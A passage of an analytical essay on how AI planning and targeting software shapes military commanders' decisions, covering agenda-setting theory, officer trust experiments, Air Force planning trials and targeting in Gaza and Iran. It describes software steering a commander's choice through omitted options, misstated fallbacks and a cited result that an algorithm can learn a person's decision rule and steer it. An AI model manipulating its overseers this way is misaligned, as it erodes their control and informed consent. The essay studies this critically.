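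Now suppose the display leaves out the patrols and shows inaction as 0. That is five points from the ideal, so the commander will accept any plan up to 10. The software can propose 9, its own optimum, and the commander approves it. That plan is four points from the ideal, which leaves the commander worse off than with no new plan.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter cannot change the fallback, and voters can look up what the law says will happen if they vote no. A commander, by contrast, has to rely on a forecast of what will happen without a strike, which may come from the same software that proposes the plan.

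Offering more plans does not necessarily help. If the software lists plans at 8, 9 and 10, the commander picks 8 and has still chosen among three courses of action. A plan at 5 would help, and the commander, unlike the voters, can send everybody back to work to produce one. The value of this power depends on how long a new plan takes. If the commander considers the delay as bad as moving two points away from 5, he or she will accept anything up to 7 to avoid it. If the delay is as bad as moving one point, the limit is 6. If it is as bad as moving three points or more, the commander will accept 8, just as he or she would without the power to order a new plan.

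A setter also has to know where the commander's limit is, which software could learn from past approvals. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, analyse an algorithm that learns how a person responds to its advice and then adjusts the advice to influence the final decision. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, such an algorithm can work out the person's decision rule from past interactions, even if it can make only truthful recommendations. A person who realises this is happening can respond strategically, but then receives only a range that contains the best decision, instead of the decision itself. The result shows that this kind of influence is possible, but does not imply that current military systems are built this way.

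*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling the agenda can apparently be enough on its own to control a group's decision, but only within a range of circumstances whose limits were not yet known. Committee members also disagree among themselves, which gives an agenda-setter more opportunities to influence the decision than a single commander does.

### Issues that never come up for decision

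Political scientists were interested in this kind of control before economists modelled it. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, an address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He argued that a society has far more potential conflicts than it can deal with, so whoever chooses which ones politics is about has already settled much of the outcome. He added that every organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others. He offered this as a way of looking at politics, which he said could not be proved.

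Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used a similar idea to criticise how their colleagues measured power. The political scientist Robert Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, and judged the most influential people to be those who successfully proposed policies. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses the people who keep issues from coming up at all. They wrote that when keeping issues out works best, no specific decision reveals it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called the practice "nondecision-making", in which somebody limits what others decide to "safe" issues.

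If a headquarters recorded only which proposals its commander accepted or rejected, its records would omit the options that nobody proposed. A commander who rejected a third of all proposed strikes might appear to be firmly in control, even if nobody had proposed sending a patrol instead.

Approval rates can also mislead in the other direction. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. Congress passes them all, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress. If developers train a planning system on a commander's past choices, a 98% approval rate could mean that the system has learned what the commander wants or that the commander has stopped checking, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

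Whether this counts as "power" depends on the definition. Bachrach and Baratz say power requires a conflict of interests or values in which one side gives way for fear of a penalty. Software has no such conflict with a commander and threatens nobody. But a note in *Two Faces of Power* allows that people can dominate without knowing it if nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that Dahl's own definition, getting somebody to do what they otherwise would not, implies a purpose. The concept of real authority avoids this dispute because it requires only effective control over decisions.

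*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for mixing covert control with a general bias in how institutions work. The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. Investigators can look for the person responsible if a contractor set a filter to favour its own weapons. But if patrols never appear as an option because the software began as a tool for pairing targets with aircraft, the design needs changing and there may be no one to blame.

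The system may also change what officers want. *The Nature of Political Power*, a textbook chapter by David Hubert, explains the political theorist Steven Lukes's 1974 argument that shaping people's preferences is a form of power. An officer who has spent ten years with software that rewards fast strikes may come to see speed as the mark of a good plan. The commander's ideal would then move towards the system's optimum, and every measure of agreement between them would improve. For military software this is a conjecture, and it is hard to test because no one can observe what the officer would otherwise have wanted.

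### Haven't staffs always done this?

Nearly everything in this account also applies to people. Intelligence officers decide what to brief, and operations officers decide which plans to develop. A staff that wants a particular plan approved can present it beside two weak ones. Mission command goes further, since it leaves whole decisions to subordinates. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes Boyd's description of it as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give the subordinate wide freedom in how to do so. The article also argues that misalignment is first of all a problem between people, not only between people and machines.

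If commanders have always depended on other people's framing, AI may only change who provides it. Aghion and Tirole's equations represent an adviser by only two numbers, e and α, so a commander who cares about results should prefer the adviser with the higher product of the two, human or not. This serious objection defeats any claim that AI has taken away an independence commanders used to have, but four differences might still justify treating software as a special case.

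A human subordinate is answerable for ignoring the commander's intent, and can lose a command or face a court martial for it. According to the article on mission command, a fallible commander can be convicted and punished, unlike a fallible robot. Fear of punishment also gives people a reason to keep their side of Boyd's contract between commander and subordinate. Yet the commander remains answerable whether the adviser is a major or a program, and armies rarely court-martial staff officers for leaving an option out of a briefing. Armies can also test software on thousands of past cases before relying on it, which they cannot do with a newly arrived major. More answerability is therefore lost when software replaces a subordinate who would have made the decision than when it replaces a staff officer who would have advised on it. A later section covers whether this loss leaves nobody fully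 responsible.

People can also disagree openly. A logistics officer can interrupt a briefing to say that the plan will run out of fuel, and a legal adviser can object without being asked. Staff sections have different jobs and often different interests, so they have reasons to find fault with one another's work. Park cites Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that competing advocates give selective information, but competition between them limits this. A single system that produces the intelligence picture, the plan and the legal summary removes some of that competition.

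However, people often keep quiet, as Carlson did. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a subordinate whose aims differ from the boss's may withhold information, because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule the subordinate's favourite plan. Suppose an officer would get 40% of what he wants if the boss chose alone, but has a 70% chance of finding his favourite plan and could get it approved if the boss stayed uninformed. He does better by saying nothing. A program has no career to protect, and its designers can require it to list objections to every plan. How useful the list is depends on whether the objections draw on anything the plan did not.

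Headquarters that use the same model also share its mistakes. Suppose a hundred headquarters each rely on a different analyst, and each analyst has a 5% chance of mistaking a certain type of clinic for a command post. About five will get it wrong, and a neighbouring headquarters may notice. If all hundred instead use one model with a 5% chance of containing the error, there is a 5% chance that they all make the mistake and a 95% chance that none do. The average number of errors is the same, but if the model is wrong, no headquarters reaches a different answer that could expose the error. An enemy who discovers the flaw can also exploit it against all of them.

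This argument is based on how forces distribute software rather than on a measured rate of shared errors. Human staffs are not fully independent either, because they attend the same schools, follow the same manuals and read the same intelligence estimates. Engineers can also correct a shared software fault more easily, by sending an update to every headquarters, whereas a bad habit among staff can survive years of retraining. Uniformity is therefore most dangerous before anyone has found the fault, which is a good reason to keep some analysts working by other methods, even if they are less accurate on average than the model.

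The effect of speed on the commander's control is harder to judge. A human staff takes hours or days to write a plan and consults the commander several times, and each time the commander can change the problem before the options are fixed. Software that turns intelligence into a finished plan in seconds can skip all of these consultations. Annett and Giordano describe how the human then moves from decision-maker to supervisor, with authority spread among designers, commanders and operators.

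But fast software could also give commanders more time. If a plan takes ten minutes instead of ten hours, a commander can reject it, change the assumptions and ask for another with less delay and less work for the staff. Park lists this kind of repeated questioning among AI's advantages for managers, since it would be impractical with human advisers. E rises if the headquarters spends the hours it saves examining the same ten decisions, but falls if it makes eighty decisions instead.

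Commanders have always shared control with human advisers, so the concern is narrower than the loss of some earlier independence. Those advisers were slow enough to interrupt and varied enough to contradict one another. Software can remove both checks without changing anyone's formal authority. It does not have to, and much depends on whether the commander chose the arrangement.

### Delegation and drift

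A commander who delegates knows which decisions they have handed over, sets limits and can take the decisions back. Suppose a commander orders that, for the next 48 hours, software may decide which vehicles in a valley the drones watch first, but may not move any drone away from a friendly convoy. The commander has intentionally given the software authority over part of the surveillance plan.

Control can also drift to the system without anyone deciding that it should. In a different headquarters, analysts begin by checking every vehicle on the list. As the list grows, they check only the top hundred, and later the top thirty. Nobody has told the commander, who still believes they check every vehicle. The software may have as much control as in the valley, and it may be doing the job well. But nobody chose the limit of thirty or is monitoring whether it is still safe.

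Aghion and Tirole distinguish two reasons a superior might approve a subordinate's plan. The superior may know enough to overrule it but hold back on minor matters, to build a reputation for stepping in only when it counts. Or the superior may rubber-stamp the plan for lack of information. In both cases the subordinate gets the preferred plan, and the paperwork looks the same.

One way to tell whether a commander still has control is to ask what they could have done when they approved the plan. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams, proposes that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it upwards. Adding explanations or confidence scores is not enough, since these have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and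 machines. By this standard, a commander with four minutes, one screen and nobody to consult could not give substantive approval, even if the plan were sound.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that keeps adjusting an AI model's authority as evidence about its performance comes in. A headquarters that followed such a policy might give its software more control every month, but this would still be deliberate delegation because somebody had chosen the rule for increasing that control.

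It also matters whether a commander can reverse a decision after delegating it. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the project later, with some loss. This suits decisions about which vehicles drones watch first, because a bad choice wastes an hour. A strike cannot be undone, so the case for requiring approval in advance is much stronger for strikes than for surveillance, even if the same software ranks both.

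Deliberate delegation can even leave a commander with more control over the result. Romer and Rosenthal found that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them. The automatic tax improves the fallback, so officials can no longer threaten voters with having no services at all. On the scale of force, suppose the commander gives a subordinate standing permission to go from 2 to 4 if the commander approves no other plan. The fallback is now only one point from the commander's ideal of 5, so the commander will reject anything above 6. The software's optimum is still 9, but a plan at 8 would no longer be approved. This works only if the display shows the new fallback correctly. If inaction still appears as 0, the commander may approve 9 as before.

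## Experiments on how officers use AI advice

The economic models of delegation assume that a commander weighs each proposal sensibly, but officers may trust software too much or too little. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether they do in surveys, simulated targeting tasks and wargames, mostly with American, Israeli and Australian personnel.

### Two exercises at the US Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific that officers on a course for theatre army staffs played on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of experience in earlier games. When they allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution.

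Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the plan had anchored the team's thinking, delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The team's attachment to the first plan fits anchoring, and the player who defended it after the flaw was discovered showed automation bias. But a flawed first draft by a major might have held the team back for just as long, and Wilcox and Metcalf did not compare the team with one that started from such a draft. They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

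Their other example comes from an exercise on 1 July, in which Army strategists in training wrote a US policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan's first recommendation did not anchor these students, who ended with a far less aggressive proposal. But the lead facilitator noticed that they had failed to address Taiwan in their papers. The scenario did not mention the island, and nothing in Donovan's output pointed them towards it.

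Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to a lack of abductive reasoning, which they describe as the ability to draw inferences about problems without precedent. They argue that a language model can only extend patterns in its training data, so no amount of prompting will produce an unforeseen insight. The exercise only weakly supports that claim. Taiwan is one of the most discussed subjects in US-China relations, so a model trained on public text had plenty of precedent for mentioning it. The students, who can reason abductively, also missed it. More probably, both the students and the model stayed within the scenario's framing of the problem. A commander who hopes that software will find what the staff has missed should therefore be careful about giving it the staff's own description of the problem.

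GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in a War College game in May 2025, Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them and had little memory of earlier exchanges. Faculty panels at the US Army War College have since given ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the college's comprehensive examination, and no examiner failed any of them. A current model would be less likely to overlook a shortage of resources, but a team would not necessarily be quicker to spot the model's remaining mistakes.

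### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how often people follow bad advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

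Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

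The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
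| Did not switch when the AI advice was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, so the cadets' greater skill at the task probably does not fully explain the gap. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited completed the survey, and the public had answered in 2022, before chatbots became common.

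Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Their figure for aversion is probably too high. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included an AI adviser, so one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received the same answer from the AI and changed nothing would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues accept that confidence in a first answer could explain some failures to switch.

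Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description had almost no effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other one. It was reasonable for cadets to consider testing, but the result also means that a one-line description of a system can change how officers respond to it, even when the description carries no information about the system's accuracy.

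The advice in this experiment was wrong about half the time, which may have kept participants alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen two hundred good recommendations in a row might follow a bad one more readily than these cadets did.

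Trainee officers in Australia seem to have ignored AI advice almost entirely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 of them control of a simulated remote weapon and showed each 12 short films. In each film, a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone, approached or walked past friendly troops, and the participant decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on how often participants chose correctly.

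The researchers had warned participants that labels might be wrong, and participants could see the person for themselves. The sample was also too small to rule out an effect. In one set of films, the estimated benefit of correct labels was 0.44 on the statistical model's scale, with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with either no benefit or a fairly large one.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes a larger and more realistic study. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led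 participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that military personnel will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. But explanations do not always help, because less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues also note that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust among people who know little about AI. An experiment also lacks the pressure of a long campaign. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, a force works through its prepared targets and starts demanding new ones.

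These results seem hard to reconcile with the War College game, where a player defended a plan that the team already knew to be flawed. The type of work may explain the difference. People who identify an aircraft or judge a strike can form their own answer, and they tend to keep it. A team planning from scratch has no answer yet, and a finished plan from software saves it a lot of work. None of these studies gave both kinds of task to the same officers, so this explanation is a guess.

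### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets and trainees have little experience of command. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed more senior officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges, many of whom had decades of service. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, and the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

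*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, a survey method that separately measures how each of several features affects one judgement. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions randomly combined nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it.

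Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so less automation did not always mean more trust.

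Lushenko takes these results as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. But the results show what officers say they would trust, which may differ from what they do with a plan on the screen and an hour to finish it. One respondent wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but an officer could sincerely believe this and still accept a convenient first draft.

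The study is about strategic-level decisions, including those about using force abroad, but officers were asked to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new technology for tasks such as strikes or intelligence collection. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, but suggests that researchers who disagree should ask directly about matters such as deterrence or ending a war.

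The survey also gave officers the number of civilian deaths as a fact. In a headquarters, that number may be an estimate from the same software whose recommendation the officers are judging. If their trust depends mainly on expected harm, they will trust a system more if it underestimates that harm.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025, the US Air Force compared plans from AI tools with plans from human teams in three trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster in the first trial without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

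For DASH-2, seven software teams had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for a target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force press release by Henley, reports that the tools generated 30 times more options than human teams and were about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, told reporters that software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes.

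The general added that some of the software's plans would not work. He gave the example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. This is an ordinary planning mistake rather than a hallucination in the usual sense, in which a model invents something. It is still dangerous, because a reviewer has to know about both the weapon and the weather to catch it. The general's remarks are compatible with the press release, since human teams also produce faulty plans.

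The number of options is another difficulty. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review the options for a single problem. According to the release, one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a possible correction. At that rate, 90 of the 300 options would be faulty. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the work, said this output lets commanders pursue several attacks at once. But no commander can compare 300 plans, so a person or, more likely, software has to reduce them to a short list. The additional plans enlarge the commander's decision space only if they reach that list.

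DASH-3, in September 2025, set broader problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part. Another release, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, states that people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, of which 48% were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool scored 97%, and the tools were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. The release gives no scores for the other tools.

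Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately made the trial hard for people. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems extended to sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. One participant was a fairly junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants read about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, then had an hour to work with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The company with the best tool had adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could process. Experienced joint planners with familiar data might have scored well above 48%.

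The release does not define "viable and tactically valid" or explain who scored the plans. It does list factors the software used, including risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Together with the general's example of the infrared weapon, this suggests that a viable plan is one that could work with the forces available. A plan can meet that standard and still be a bad choice. In the earlier example, bombing the building that might be a clinic would have been viable as long as an aircraft with a suitable bomb was in range.

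The organisers also framed the problem by writing the scenario, supplying the commander's intent and the weapons data, and introducing weather effects by hand. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. The 97% therefore measures how well the best software solved problems that people had already defined. Such software could still help a staff check the feasibility of its own plans and generate new ones.

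Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, said the AI provided "a solid starting point to build from" and described some of its output as "about 80% solutions". Her experience is encouraging, but a solid starting point can also anchor a team to the AI's plan. Neither release reports whether teams that began with an AI plan considered fewer alternatives.

### Several framings at US Forces Japan

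Planners at US Forces Japan, the headquarters for American forces in that country, used AI to help frame problems in real campaign planning. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) is an account by a Marine Corps planner there. The staff used language models, mainly through Maven, which gave them access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

The headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. Planners asked the models to define the headquarters' roles, missions and functions within a single framework. Each result was orderly and easy to defend but failed in a different place, usually because it put one role above another. Generating a new version took little effort, so the planners could produce several and work out where and why each failed.

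They concluded that no single framework would fit. They recommended accepting three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions, instead of asking the commander to choose the least flawed framework. This left the commander free to set priorities within each role.

Denzel argues that more information cannot settle which objective should come first when resources are too limited to pursue them all. A commander has to choose, and AI can hide the need for that choice by producing a plan that gives every objective similar weight. Denzel has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision. He wants planners to show commanders several AI-generated framings, with an analysis of where each one fails.

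In his account, the planners in Japan asked for several solutions and looked for faults in them, whereas the War College team asked for one and became attached to it. The planners used the time that software saved to understand the problem better, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms makes the commander more likely to be informed. But they also had a different model, a real headquarters they knew well and more time than a game allows, so their method may not fully explain the difference.

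There was no comparison group either, and a capable staff might have found the same conflict without AI. The recommendation to keep three roles came from the planners, who understood the headquarters well enough to recognise when a neat framework misrepresented it. Asking for several framings would help less if they all omitted the same thing and nobody on the staff noticed.

### Changing minds and leaving out options

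Software might also influence decisions by gradually changing what officers want. Outside the military, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that language models from four leading companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

Those experiments concerned political opinions, so they do not show whether officers would adopt a slanted planning tool's priorities. Framing can also influence a decision without changing anyone's views, as in the building example.

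Researchers have mostly tested advice that people could see and reject. In the West Point experiment, the aircraft was on the screen before any advice arrived. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because software gave no alert, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The Australian trainees watched the whole scene themselves, and Lushenko's officers read every feature they were judging. The exercise without Taiwan came closest to testing a missing option, but only by accident and without a comparison group.

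A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of officers the same intelligence and the same planning tool, but remove a sensible option, such as continued surveillance, from one group's screen. They could then count how many officers in each group chose that option or asked about it. Two more groups could get the same two lists of options from a human staff officer. If officers looked beyond the staff officer's list more often than the software's, this would support treating AI framing as a special problem. If they did so equally often, the problem would be one that commanders already face with their staffs.

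The armed forces could also check whether the software is leaving out options in daily use, for example by having a separate team plan from the same intelligence without the software and comparing the results. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI affects its users. The former senior military official suggested that "maybe that hasn't been put in place" because of the pace and urgency of deployment.

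## Targeting in Gaza and Iran: what human approval amounted to

Israel has used AI software to find targets in Gaza since the war there began in October 2023, and the United States used such software in Iran from 28 February 2026. Both campaigns involved wartime pressure that experiments lack. Both militaries say that people decided on every strike. How much control those people had depends on who drew up the list of targets, what the approving officer saw, how long the review took and whether anyone had grounds to refuse. Most of the detail comes from officers and officials who spoke anonymously.

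### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and another called Lavender to mark people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. The Guardian reported in December 2023 that the military's website described the Gospel's goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. Analysts could meet that goal by teaching the machine their standards or by no longer checking its recommendations.

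The main account of Lavender, Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Commanders chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

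Staff had checked several hundred names from Lavender's list by hand and found about 90% correct. About two weeks into the war, the army therefore allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the machine had picked someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family's home, where the air force often bombed him. For a junior militant, the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths.

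If this account is right, software and the people who configured it had done most of the framing before an officer saw a name. The training examples determined who counted as a militant, and one of Abraham's sources said they included civil defence workers. The threshold set how many people would come up for review. Where's Daddy? suggested when and where to strike, which affected which relatives would be nearby. The officer could reject a target, but a 20-second check of the target's sex gave almost no grounds for doing so.

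At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. That rate is rough, and if staff checked 300 names, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 2,400 to 5,000 people. The military did not attack everyone Lavender marked. Checking for women would have caught few of the mistakes. If one in ten of the wrongly marked people were women, which is only a guess, officers would have removed 370 names and left 3,330.

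The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement published by the Guardian in April 2024. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. The Guardian found a video of a 2023 talk in which a senior officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from the known ones. The officer's description is hard to reconcile with the military's denial, though the officer also said that people make the decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing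 up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed. The 20-second and 10% figures still depend on what the officers told Abraham.

The dispute over whether Lavender is an AI system or a database matters less than it may seem, because if officers treated an entry as sufficient reason to strike, they had the same amount of control whether an algorithm or a clerk had made it. In Iran, an entry that people had made years earlier led to the best-documented failure of the war.

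### The first day in Iran

Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days.

Accounts differ on what the AI contributed. Prospect writes that Maven generated the targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. The Decoder credits the suggestions to Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, whereas *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents.

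Albergotti's sources, mostly former officials, also say that thousands of people build the list of fixed targets over many years by gathering intelligence and studying satellite photographs. Central Command keeps the list, and military lawyers examine it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Albergotti adds that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, rather than bases that have been on the list for decades.

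These accounts are consistent if Maven drew many of its suggestions from the existing list. On the first day, it would then mainly have ranked known sites and matched them with weapons, rather than found new ones. Even so, ranking helps determine which old entries become strikes before anyone has rechecked them.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. No report contradicts him on this. But his statement is about formal authority and does not cover what the approvers knew.

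### How a school stayed on the target list

Shortly after 11 a.m. on 28 February, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, but the local prosecutor lowered this to 156 in April, and Amnesty International gives the same figure. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. The lower figures have better support because Airwars and the prosecutor counted identified victims.

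The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, notes that the school later had its own website and was active on social media.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, that tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's audit office had warned of long-standing deficiencies.

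The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the old label to Central Command, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Gizmodo. The Times also found that the imagery in use was seven years old. Pictures from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, so the age of the images may not fully explain the mistake. A reviewer who expects a naval facility could take a new wall for part of it. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would not have had much reason for doubt unless they compared newer pictures with older ones.

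Another available check was target vetting, in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting is optional under American doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

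Amnesty International found that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

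NPR reports that a public clinic was also hit. It had been walled off from the base around 2024 and opened in 2025. The analyst's 2019 note could not have mentioned it, so connecting the two databases might have saved the school but not the clinic. Protecting the clinic would have required someone to look at the site as it was in 2026. The published accounts do not establish whether planners aimed at the clinic or damaged it while striking something else.

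### A classification without a language model

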